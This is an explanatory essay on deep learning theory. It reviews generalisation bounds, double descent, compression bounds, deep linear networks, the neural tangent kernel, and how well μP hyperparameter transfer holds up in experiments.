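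They then compared each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by generalisation gap. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Spectral bound (based on how much each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 |
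| Path norm (based on the sizes of the parameters along each route through the network) | 0.37 |
| A sharpness measure (how easily changes to the parameters spoil the fit) | 0.48 |

A correlation of −0.54 means that the spectral bound ranked about 77% of network pairs in the wrong order, so an engineer choosing between two of these networks would usually have done better to pick the one with the worse guarantee. The sharpness measure ranked about 74% of pairs correctly, which is much better than chance but not good enough to replace testing.

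Even these averages may overstate how well the measures predict generalization. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 of the measures in many experimental settings separately instead of averaging over them. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting.

The theorems were true, but it was a mistake to expect the quantities in them to distinguish networks that generalise from networks that don't. An upper bound on the gap between training and test error can be correct and still rank two networks in the wrong order. Of the five tests for relying on a deduction, the theory did well on measurable quantities, but its estimates of the error were too large to use.

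### Double descent

Classical theory also seemed to imply that test error would be lowest at an intermediate model size, because a model that is too simple misses real patterns and one that is too flexible fits noise. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that this U-shaped curve is followed by a second fall. Test error falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. They saw this pattern, called double descent, in neural networks and several other methods.

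A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose we fit n noisy examples by adjusting d coefficients. When d equals n, there is normally one perfect fit, and its coefficients may have to be very large to match every noisy label. Predictions between the examples then swing wildly. When d is greater than n, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Adding another coefficient can't increase that smallest sum, because the old solution still fits with the new coefficient set to zero. The fit therefore tends to get smoother as the model grows.

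Small coefficients don't reliably indicate good generalisation either. Zhang and colleagues fitted linear models of this type to MNIST, with and without standard image preprocessing. Preprocessing cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the size of the solution (the square root of that sum) rose from about 220 to 390.

It is also debatable how much double descent conflicts with the classical picture. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Alicia Curth and colleagues argues that, for several of Belkin's simpler methods, the curve becomes a single U when plotted against the number of effective parameters instead of the total number. That paper doesn't cover deep networks.

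### Guarantees from compression

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theorists already had the tools to explain all this. He describes a bound, older than deep learning, that gives each function h its own weight P(h). Someone chooses the weights before seeing the data, and they must add up to no more than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

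true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If all M functions have equal weight, this is essentially the earlier bound. We can instead give more weight to functions that a computer can store in a shorter file. For a network that compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is then roughly C ln 2, so the bound depends on the network that training found.

The network has 1.6 million parameters and takes up 6.6 megabytes uncompressed, which gives a bound of 19 on the gap. With 50,000 images, the compressed file has to be smaller than about 18 kilobytes for the bound to drop below 1. If someone could compress the network to 1,000 bytes, the bound would be 0.24.

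This calculation also shows why compression can distinguish the two networks in the random-label experiment. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits (21 kilobytes) of information about them. No general compression method could compress it below 18 kilobytes. The network trained on true labels has no such minimum, because most of those labels can be predicted from the images.

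PAC-Bayes bounds are closely related, but they apply to a network drawn at random from many similar ones instead of to a single network. If small changes to the parameters do little harm, only the first few digits of each parameter matter, and the bound is smaller. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this approach to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. Their bounds don't cover ordinary networks, whose parameters are fixed.

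Later bounds cover fixed networks. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed in 2022, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Researchers have since extended such bounds to language models with billions of parameters, which required them to allow for a loss with no upper limit and for tokens that depend on one another. Some of the newer bounds become tighter as the models grow.

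These bounds make testable predictions, since a researcher can calculate the 16.6% without looking at any test images and anyone can then check it. But the calculation requires the trained network, so a laboratory can't use it to decide what to train. Testing on 10,000 fresh images would also be far more precise, giving the error to within about 1.4 percentage points with the same confidence. If compression alters the network, the guarantee applies only to the altered version. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noisy part of the classifier makes a good bound possible, but no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier.

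The rest of Wilson's case consists of retrodictions. He shows that a polynomial with powers up to 150 can fit pure noise exactly, yet finds a sensible curve through structured data with a penalty on the higher powers. Gaussian processes, which statisticians used long before the deep learning boom, also fit CIFAR-10 perfectly with some of the labels altered and still generalise reasonably well. He traces double descent back to work from 1989, and he cites a 2025 paper that uses compression bounds to explain the already known scaling laws of language models. These examples are good evidence that neural networks share this behaviour with other models and that the old theorems are compatible with it, but they don't show that anyone could have used the theorems to predict it.

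In *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, Hoogland (2023) calls the pursuit of bounds misguided and recommends singular learning theory instead. Ege Erdil commented on the post that theories of deep learning had so far mostly rationalised what people had already observed. Another commenter replied that singular learning theory had not yet predicted non-trivial properties of real networks either.

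It is still unclear why trained networks compress so well. Wilson says that larger networks often compress better than smaller ones, and calls the reason a "fascinating open question". One idea is that parameter settings that tolerate small changes make up a larger share of all possible settings as a network grows, so training is more likely to find them. He cites an experiment in which researchers guessed parameters at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained in the usual way.

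Sterkenburg and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the compressed networks generalise because they are simple. They know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation, and a model's description can be short in one code and long in another. Wilson's bound is consistent with their objection. It holds for any weights assigned to functions in advance, even weights that favour bizarre functions, because only a few functions can have large weights. A network with a short description is therefore unlikely to fit its training data by luck. The bound includes nothing about photographs or gradient descent, and a theorist would need to know something about both to predict before training that a network will fit its data and have a short description.

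## Which simplified networks can be solved exactly?

To predict before training how well a network will generalise, a theorist has to work out what gradient descent will do. Nobody can do this on paper for an ordinary network, so theorists began with simpler ones, much as physicists derived Boyle's law for molecules that have no size. The output of an ordinary network is a nonlinear function of both its input and its parameters. Removing the nonlinearity in the input gives a deep linear network, while removing the nonlinearity in the parameters gives a linearised network, which researchers study through a function called the neural tangent kernel. In both cases they can solve the equations of training and compare the solution with experiments.

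### Deep linear networks

Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters and then applies a nonlinear function to the result. A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear function, so with two layers its output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the matrices. The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the second layer doesn't let the network compute anything that a single layer couldn't. It does change training, because the parameters of one layer multiply those of the other.

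The smallest example has one parameter in each layer and the output w₂w₁x. Suppose that the average of x² is 1 and the correct output is sx. The loss is then ½(s − w₁w₂)², and gradient descent with very small steps changes the parameters at the rates

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

Here t is training time, and τ is a constant that is smaller when the learning rate is larger. Let a = w₁w₂, which is how much of s the network has learned so far. If the two parameters start equal, they stay equal, so w₁² and w₂² are both a. The product rule then gives

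τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, then it speeds up, and it levels off as a approaches s. Starting from a₀, the network reaches half of s at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) that the same equation can describe a two-layer network with many units. The singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and correct outputs into components, each with its own strength s. Under certain assumptions, each component grows according to this equation, independently of the others.

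For example, suppose a network must learn the properties of robins and trout, which share 15 properties and have two more each. The input has one number for each animal, √2 for the animal in question and 0 for the other. The decomposition gives a component of strength 4 for the average of the two animals' properties and a component of strength 1 for the difference between them. If both components start at 0.001, the average reaches half strength at about 1.04τ and the difference at about 3.45τ. At 2τ the network has learned nearly all of the average but only 5% of the difference, so its score for "can fly" is 0.53 for the robin and 0.47 for the trout, when the correct scores are 1 and 0.

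With a single layer, both components would reach half strength at about 0.69τ, so the second layer makes the network learn them one after the other. A starting size ten times smaller delays the common part by 0.29τ and the difference by 1.15τ, which separates the two stages further. Simon and colleagues cite work showing that extra layers and the noise from small batches also strengthen this tendency to learn in stages.

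The solution depends on three auxiliary assumptions:

- The inputs are whitened, meaning that the different input numbers are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. The pixels of a photograph aren't like this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.
- The initial parameters are small, balanced between the layers and aligned with the components, so that the components don't mix.
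- Time is continuous, which means that the learning rate is low enough for the separate steps to approximate a smooth curve.

The formula can hold approximately without exact alignment. When Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks starting from small random parameters, the components grew much as the formula predicts. A small network with a nonlinear function (tanh) in its hidden layer behaved similarly.

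The main weakness of a deep linear network is that it can compute only linear functions. For example, it can't learn to output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on and 0 otherwise. Its output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of its outputs for each, so if it outputs 1 for each switch alone, it must output 2 instead of 0 when both are on. Such a network also couldn't fit random labels on 50,000 photographs, which the networks of Zhang and colleagues did.

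### The neural tangent kernel

A linearised network keeps the nonlinear functions in its layers. What it simplifies is the effect of the parameters, by using the straight-line approximation around their starting values θ₀:

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

Here g(x) lists how fast the output for input x changes with each parameter at the start of training. It can be a very complicated function of a photograph x, but it doesn't change during training.

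Suppose the network takes a training step on an example x′ for which its output is too high by e. With a squared loss, the parameters change by −ηe g(x′), where η is the learning rate. The output for any other input x then changes by −ηe K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

This function K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a correction on one input changes the output for another. If K is large for two photographs of frogs, correcting the network on one also shifts its output for the other.

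With n training examples, the values of K for every pair form an n-by-n matrix, and this matrix determines the course of training. Certain patterns of error across the examples (the eigenvectors of the matrix) shrink without mixing. Each has a number λ, its eigenvalue, and shrinks as e^(−λt), so a pattern with an eigenvalue ten times smaller takes ten times as long to disappear. If every eigenvalue is positive, the network eventually fits all the training labels, whatever they are. If its outputs also start at zero, its final output is

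f(x) = k(x)·K⁻¹y

where y lists the training labels, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training example, and K⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. This is kernel regression, a much simpler method that theorists already understood well.

An ordinary network can behave almost exactly like this if it is wide enough. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed formula and stops changing during training. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the output depends on N parameters, and its slope with respect to each is about 1/√N. Moving each parameter by 1/√N in the right direction changes the output by about N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. With a million parameters, each moves by only 0.001, which is too little to change the slopes much.

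These tiny movements happen throughout the network. Jacot and colleagues' formula has a separate term for learning in the earlier layers, and they point out that although each hidden unit changes very little, the units' combined change is significant. This conflicts with the claim in the LessWrong post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* that only the last layer's parameters change noticeably.

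### Predicting test error

The kernel also makes it possible to calculate how well a linearised network generalises. An earlier group led by the same Jamie Simon, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, gave a particularly simple version of the formula. The kernel splits the function that the network is trying to learn into components, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ and a size vᵢ. After n examples, the network has learned a fraction

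Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

of component i, on average. The constant κ takes whatever value makes all the fractions add up to n, so each new example adds one unit of learning for the components to share. With noiseless labels and no regularisation, the average squared error on new inputs is

test error = n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) × Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ²

Suppose a kernel has 10 components with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 components with eigenvalue 0.001. With 20 examples, κ is about 0.091, so the network learns 92% of each strong component and 1% of each weak one. If the target has an average square of 1 and consists only of strong components, the test error is about 0.012. If it consists only of weak components, the error is about 1.70, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. This happens because the network wrongly fits strong components to data produced by the weak ones.

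The formula also suggests an explanation for the random-label experiment. Random labels have little of their weight in the strong components, so a linearised network can fit them perfectly without learning anything that applies to new images. True labels probably have much more of their weight there.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the measured errors of networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units. The two agreed well on every problem they tested, including artificial problems and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The agreement remained good when they reduced the width to 20 on one of the problems. Their derivation isn't rigorous, because it replaces the network's features with independent random numbers. The formula also requires the eigenvalues and the sizes of the target's components, which they had to estimate from a large sample of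 labelled data for the image datasets.

A more recent method requires less information. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) replaced the exact components with polynomials in the data's main directions of variation. This let them estimate the eigenvalues from the data's covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. A simple polynomial in directions with a lot of variation gets a large eigenvalue. Using these estimates and a measured polynomial description of the target, they predicted how test error changes with the number of examples for kernel regression on real images, including ImageNet.

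Karkada and colleagues also identified the conditions their approximation needs. The kernel must not vary too quickly compared with the spread of the data, the data must look roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped along each direction), and for some kernels the data must also have many effective dimensions. Surprisingly, the approximation works better on complex images than on simple ones, such as better on CIFAR photographs than on MNIST digits. These findings come close to meeting the second test for relying on a deduction, that its range of validity is known, though the range was found partly by experiment.

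### Where the kernel fails

All these predictions concern kernel regression or networks that closely resemble it, and theorems are little help in identifying those networks. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that a two-layer network stays close enough to its starting point if it is wide enough. On the paper's small test problems, the proof requires 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ units. That width is sufficient but not necessary, since the experiments above showed good agreement with 500 units. At practical widths, researchers therefore have to test experimentally whether the approximation holds.

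The scale of a network's output matters as well as its width. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the large network's output by 30, its parameters hardly moved even though the loss fell, which researchers call lazy training. When they multiplied the output by 0.1 instead, the parameters grew and clustered around the directions that the small network used. This is rich training, in which the network learns features, meaning that it substantially changes how it represents its inputs. Infinitely wide networks can learn features too, if their output is scaled down enough. The distinction between lazy and rich training may be one of degree, since *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that the last hidden layer moved significantly even in networks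 with far more parameters than their data required.

A linearised network can't learn features, because g(x) never changes, so its predictions overestimate how much data real networks need. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found realistic settings in which the test error of ordinary networks follows a distinctly steeper power law in the number of examples than the error of their kernels. If a network's error falls as n^(−0.5) and its kernel's as n^(−0.25), for example, cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data for the network and 10,000 times as much for the kernel. Vyas and colleagues also found that an ordinary network's kernel keeps changing through most of training, and that the gap remained even when they took the kernel from a network already trained on a fixed number of examples.

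The gap can be very large for functions with many nested steps. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) studies a zigzag that a network can build by repeatedly folding a line in half, doubling the number of teeth with each layer. It proves that the number of examples the kernel needs grows at least as fast as 4^L, where L is the number of layers, so ten more layers multiply this minimum by about a million. For the best possible learning method, the number grows only as a power of L. The comparison doesn't establish that gradient descent comes close to that best method.

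Kernel calculations can still be accurate for a network that has already learned its features. *More Than a Toy* (2022) calculated the kernel of a 34-layer image network already trained on ImageNet, then used it for regression on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. An estimate based on the regression's training data closely matched its test error for different amounts of data and regularisation. The best version had a test error of 19.9%. The paper attributes the advantage of pretrained networks over randomly initialised ones mainly to features that fit the task better. Kernel theory can predict the regression's test error once the network has those features, but not that the original training will produce them.

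### Models that are nonlinear in both ways

Deep linear and linearised networks are solvable because their training depends on the data only through a fixed summary. For a deep linear network, the summary is the correlations among inputs and correct outputs, and for a linearised network it is the kernel matrix and the labels. In an ordinary network, the gradient for a hidden unit depends on averages over the inputs that currently activate it. Those inputs change as the unit's parameters change, so a theorist needs new averages at every step. Researchers have solved some fully nonlinear networks by choosing data or units for which they can calculate these averages.

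One group of models has random Gaussian inputs and a multi-index target, which depends on only a few directions in the input. Suppose the input has 100 numbers and the target is a cubic function of a single unknown direction. There are about 170,000 independent cubic functions of 100 numbers. If the data vary equally in every direction, the kernel of a fully connected network has practically the same eigenvalue for all of them, so it learns about the same fraction of each. These fractions can't add up to more than the number of examples, so the kernel needs on the order of 170,000 examples to learn the target well. A network that learns features can learn the direction itself, which takes only 100 numbers to describe. Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that such networks need fewer examples than kernel methods.

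In another solvable model, the hidden units square their inputs. The output is then

Σaᵢ(wᵢ·x)² = x·Mx

where wᵢ lists the parameters feeding unit i and aᵢ is the unit's weight in the output. M is a single matrix that combines all the units, so a theorist can follow M instead of each unit separately. Simon and colleagues cite four papers from 2025 that calculate how such networks train and how their error changes with scale. The price is that these networks can compute only quadratic functions. Other recent papers solve simplified forms of attention, the operation that language models use to combine information from different tokens, or networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face.

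Simon and colleagues conclude that each of these models captures part of nonlinear learning, but "no unified framework has emerged". This isn't surprising, because the simplifications that make one model solvable often don't apply to the next. The units in a language model, for example, can't be combined into a single matrix as squared units can, and text isn't a set of Gaussian random numbers. A more general theory would need a way to find out which averages over the data matter as the features change, and nobody knows how to do this for realistic data.

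### What carries over to ordinary networks

Exact numbers from a network's linear approximation also hold for the network itself when it stays close to that approximation. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that this is nearly true of fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model a little further on a new task. A network that learns features during its original training doesn't stay close to the approximation.

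The order of learning carries over better to networks that learn features. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks of this kind on polynomial targets, using artificial data and CIFAR-like images, and measured how long each network took to reach a fixed error. The kernel's eigenvalues predicted which polynomials the networks would learn sooner, but the learning time grew as 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, instead of 1/λ as in a linearised network. A component with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took only about 10 times as long to learn, instead of 100.

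A deep linear network may explain the square root. Suppose a single input number has variance γ and the target is that number rescaled to have variance 1. For this target, the kernel's eigenvalue and the learning speed of a linearised network are both proportional to γ. In a network with two linear layers, the early growth rate is proportional to √γ. The calculation covers only linear targets, but it matches a measurement on nonlinear networks that kernel theory predicts incorrectly.

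*Neural networks* (2023), a review, describes work on self-supervised learning, which trains networks on unlabelled data, where design choices that worked for deep linear models also worked for highly nonlinear networks. This can suggest ideas to test, but it doesn't give a margin of error for predictions about a network nobody has trained.

Theorists can't predict even the order of learning unless they know what the components are. For images, polynomials in the main directions of variation work reasonably well as components, at least for simple networks. For language, the nearest equivalent is Cagnetta and colleagues' result that more text lets a network use links between more distant tokens. Their calculation ranks those links by distance, so it can't be used to predict whether a language model will learn arithmetic before translation.

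## Has theory told engineers anything they could not have found by trial?

Even without an exact solution, a rule for choosing the learning rate would save engineers a lot of money when they train a large network, because trying five learning rates at full size means paying for five full-sized runs. They can look for the best settings on a small network instead, but those settings often work badly on a larger one. Theorists who study very wide networks have derived how the settings should change with width. Their result, the maximal update parameterization (μP), is probably the best example of deep learning theory with a practical use.

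### Two kinds of infinitely wide network

Each layer passes on sums over its units, and an average over many units is easier to predict than a single unit. An average of 4,096 independent random numbers of size 1 typically differs from its expected value by about 0.016, and with infinitely many numbers the error disappears. Theorists therefore let the width, the number of units in a layer, go to infinity and study the units as a population.

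The network's behavior in this limit depends on how small the output layer's parameters are. Suppose the last hidden layer has n units with values hᵢ of about 1, and the output is Σaᵢhᵢ. The parameters aᵢ start with random signs, so the terms partly cancel, and the sum is only about √n times the size of one term. To get a starting output of about 1, programmers normally give each aᵢ a size of 1/√n.

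Training moves the hidden units in directions that reduce the loss, so their effects on the output add up instead of cancelling. If each of n units moved by 1, and each had an output weight of size 1/√n, the output would change by n × 1/√n = √n. It needs to change by only about 1, so in a wide network each unit barely moves. The neural tangent kernel describes this behavior, which is called lazy training.

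If the aᵢ have size 1/n instead, every unit can move by 1 while the output changes by n × 1/n = 1. Training is then rich, and the network learns features at any width. The output starts close to zero and grows during training. Several groups worked this out around 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. Simon and colleagues credit two later papers, including one by Greg Yang and Edward Hu in 2021, with extending the result to networks of any depth.

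### Why each layer needs its own learning rate

Shrinking the output layer is only part of the solution. Yang, Hu and colleagues show why in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), using a two-layer linear network with one input number x and n hidden units:

f = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ)x

In the standard setup, each uᵢ starts with a size of about 1 and each vᵢ with a size of about 1/√n. The slope for uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, and the slope for vᵢ is proportional to uᵢ. A step with a learning rate of 1 therefore adds cvᵢ to uᵢ and cuᵢ to vᵢ, where c is a number of about 1 that depends on the training example. The output changes by

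c(Σuᵢ² + Σvᵢ²)x

plus a term that doesn't grow with width. The first sum comes from changing the output layer and is about n. The second comes from changing the first layer and is about 1. With 10,000 hidden units, a single step therefore changes the output by about 10,000.

Dividing the learning rate by n reduces the output layer's contribution to about 1, but it also reduces the first layer's to 1/n, so the first layer hardly learns. μP solves this by starting each vᵢ at 1/n, which makes Σvᵢ² about 1/n, and by using a learning rate of 1/n for the output layer and n for the first layer. The contributions are then (1/n) × n for the output layer and n × (1/n) for the first layer, both about 1 at any width.

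Engineers usually train language models with a different update rule called Adam, which moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate η at each step, however steep its slope. A hidden unit with n inputs of about 1 can then change by nη in one step, because the parameter changes line up with the inputs and all push the same way. For the change to stay about 1, η must shrink as 1/n. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of n numbers, is different. The network simply looks up the token's list, without summing over the width, so the learning rate can stay the same. The rules for Adam are:

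| Part of the network | Starting size of parameters | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | constant | constant |
| Hidden layers | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/n | 1/n |

In the standard setup, the output layer starts at 1/√n and all layers share one learning rate. μP also changes a scaling factor in attention.

### From 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion

Yang and Hu had derived μP for ordinary gradient descent. *Tensor Programs V* extended it to Adam and tested whether it allowed settings to be copied from small networks to large ones. For image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate in the standard setup shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best learning rate for a width of 128 was also the best for 8,192.

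They then tuned small language models and copied the settings to versions of BERT and GPT-3, two well-known models of the time:

| Large model | Small model | Cost of tuning | Loss with copied settings | Loss with existing settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 350 million parameters | 13 million | about one BERT-large training run | 1.683 | 1.731 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 40 million | 7% of the training run | 1.98 | 2.03 |

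When they copied the settings to BERT-large without μP, training diverged.

Yang and colleagues report two flaws in the GPT-3 comparison. The rerun with the existing settings used a different form of attention by mistake. It also used lower numerical precision than the μP model, which had kept diverging until they raised its precision. Some of the gain may therefore not come from μP. Nobody searched for the best settings at 6.7 billion parameters, so the experiment shows only that the copied settings were good.

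A translation model with 40 million parameters was small enough to tune directly. The researchers could use the same amount of computation to try 5 combinations of settings on this model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Over 25 repeats, the median translation score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with settings copied from the narrower model.

Some settings could not be copied from a small model to a large one. Yang and colleagues did not expect μP to work for settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, because their best values depend on the data as well as the model. The best starting size for the parameters also changed with the number of layers. For language models, copying generally worked only if the small model had a width of at least about 256.

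### Why the learning rate settles before the loss

As a μP network gets wider, its best learning rate and its loss both approach limits, but the learning rate does so faster. A small network can therefore have nearly the same best learning rate as a large one but a much worse loss. Yang and colleagues left open the puzzle of why the learning rate converges faster.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out when tuning a small network saves computation. Suppose that at width n the loss is about n^(−α) above its limit, and the best learning rate is about n^(−β) away from its limit. Near the best learning rate, a graph of loss against learning rate looks like a parabola, so an error of n^(−β) in the learning rate raises the loss by about n^(−2β). Tuning the small network saves computation if this increase shrinks faster than the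 loss gap, which requires β > α/2. If α and β are both 0.5, making the small network four times wider halves its loss gap but cuts the increase from the wrong learning rate to a quarter. Ghosh and colleagues also give simple examples that don't meet the condition, so a network can have a well-behaved infinite-width limit without being useful for tuning.

In *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), Soufiane Hayou proved that the best learning rate for deep linear networks converges as width grows. Work by Lorenzo Noci and colleagues, cited in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), partly explains learning rate transfer in realistic networks. It shows that μP keeps the sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature, very similar across widths. The one-parameter training run failed once the learning rate times the curvature exceeded 2. If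 the largest curvature doesn't depend on width, the highest usable learning rate probably doesn't either.

### The assumptions behind the rule

The derivation assumes that each update lines up with the layer's inputs and that the parameters do not. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of alignment while training language models and found that the assumptions held only briefly at the start of training.

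One reason is the batch size. The part of an update that comes from a single token lines up perfectly with that token's input, but each step in these runs combined 1,048,576 tokens, and the parts from other tokens interfere. If the tokens were unrelated, the interference would be about √(B/n) times as large as the token's own part, where B is the number of tokens and n is the number of inputs to the layer. For a layer with 6,144 inputs, that is about 13 times. The interference disappears in the infinite-width limit, where n is much larger than B.

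Kosson and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, can make up for the failed assumption. The size of the updates relative to the parameters eventually becomes proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. When a network becomes 16 times wider, μP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the relative updates become four times smaller, as the theory requires, but the learning rate transfers poorly. If engineers multiply λ by 16, the relative updates don't change, and the learning rate transfers well. The version that works best therefore contradicts the theory for most of training. In long runs, the remaining benefit of μP's scaling comes from smaller updates at the start, and Kosson and colleagues could often reproduce it by raising the learning rate more gradually.

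Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, give a different explanation. They identified four differences between μP and a standard setup and tested all 16 combinations on language models with up to about a billion parameters. Changing only the embedding layer's learning rate made the standard setup transfer as well as μP. Giving μP the standard embedding learning rate made training unstable. The starting size of the output layer, which is important in the theory of lazy and rich training, made almost no difference. The most stable setups transferred well without weight decay, and adding it didn't fix the unstable ones. Kalra and Barkeshli ran each configuration only once, on a single dataset.

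This result is less damaging to the theory than it may seem. The standard setup already divided every learning rate by the width, so the experiments didn't test whether hidden layers need the 1/n rule. Yang and colleagues had warned in 2022 that dividing every learning rate by the width would stop wide networks from learning their embeddings. But the theory had not led anyone to expect that slow embeddings would make training unstable.

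### Deeper networks and longer training

Developers can make a network deeper as well as wider. When they add layers, they can keep the network stable by multiplying each layer's contribution by 1/depth or 1/√depth. Simon and colleagues report that these choices lead language models to qualitatively different solutions, and that it isn't clear which limit is more important to study. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, raise further questions about the number and size of the blocks. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites experiments with μP on these models. It also cites evidence that copied settings help mainly early in training unless engineers adjust the weight decay.

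Other researchers have adapted μP to new architectures. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) proposes fixing the average change across layers, instead of the change in every layer, for networks with branches. *LpWM* (2026), a paper on networks that learn to model their surroundings, found that the learning rate transferred across widths with occasional exceptions.

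Longer training is a more serious difficulty, because the derivation keeps the number of steps fixed as the width grows, but developers often increase the training text in proportion to the number of parameters. A network 16 times wider has roughly 256 times as many parameters, so it gets 256 times as much text and, with the same batch size, 256 times as many steps. Under these conditions, Kalra and Barkeshli found that with strong weight decay, the harm from a slightly wrong learning rate no longer shrank as the networks grew. According to *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026), theorists' understanding of this case is still limited.

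### μP and the five tests

μP clearly passes two of the five tests for relying on a deduction. Its quantities are easy to measure, and experiments largely confirmed the theory's new prediction that the best learning rate would stay the same across widths.

It does worse on the other three. The derivation describes what happens as the width goes to infinity, but real networks are finite. It doesn't give the width at which the rule becomes accurate, and the figure of about 256 came from experiments. It also doesn't give the error at a width of 4,096, so engineers have to estimate that from training runs. Researchers checked the alignment assumption separately and found that it failed for most of training. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully account for how well the method works.

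It would therefore be sensible to check a copied learning rate on a medium-sized network before a very large run. A network with a quarter of the width has about a sixteenth of the parameters, so the check takes much less compute than finding the mistake in the large run.

### Could engineers have found μP by trial?

The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan doubted the practical value of this kind of theory in *Quick Paper Review*, his April 2026 response to Simon and colleagues. He called rules like μP the notable exception to the field's lack of practical results, but argued that people could also find such rules empirically or derive them from simple toy models. Engineers had told him that academic theories of this kind had not been useful for large language models.

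Engineers probably could have found μP by trial. Kalra and Barkeshli describe an empirical method in which developers tune several small models, fit a curve to the best learning rates and extrapolate. The searches take a lot of compute, and the curve may be wrong outside the measured range. Engineers who fit a curve for one shared learning rate also wouldn't learn from it that the embedding layer needs a different one. With three possible rules for each of the embedding, hidden and output layers, they would have to test 27 combinations at several widths. A large laboratory could do that, but the theory identified one combination in advance.

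Chan's point about toy models is a good argument that the heavy mathematics is unnecessary, but it is not an argument against deduction. The network with one input number is a toy model, and working out its learning rates still means deducing them from the update rule. An engineer who derives the 1/n rule in a few lines is also using theory.

More use of μP is also documented than Chan's conversations suggest. Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models that used variants of it, including Cerebras-GPT in 2023 and Cohere's Command A in 2025. The evidence for other commercial models is indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used μP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the work of Yang and colleagues. Microsoft's blog post *µTransfer* also describes testing the method with OpenAI researchers.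 None of this evidence shows how much μP improved these models.

One commenter defended the theory on different grounds, arguing that if sophisticated theories of the learning process still can't explain the best language models, the missing complexity is probably in the data, which is worth knowing. Chan replied that the random-label experiment had already supported a similar conclusion in 2016, and that simpler toy models of networks' internal features had led to more useful tools.

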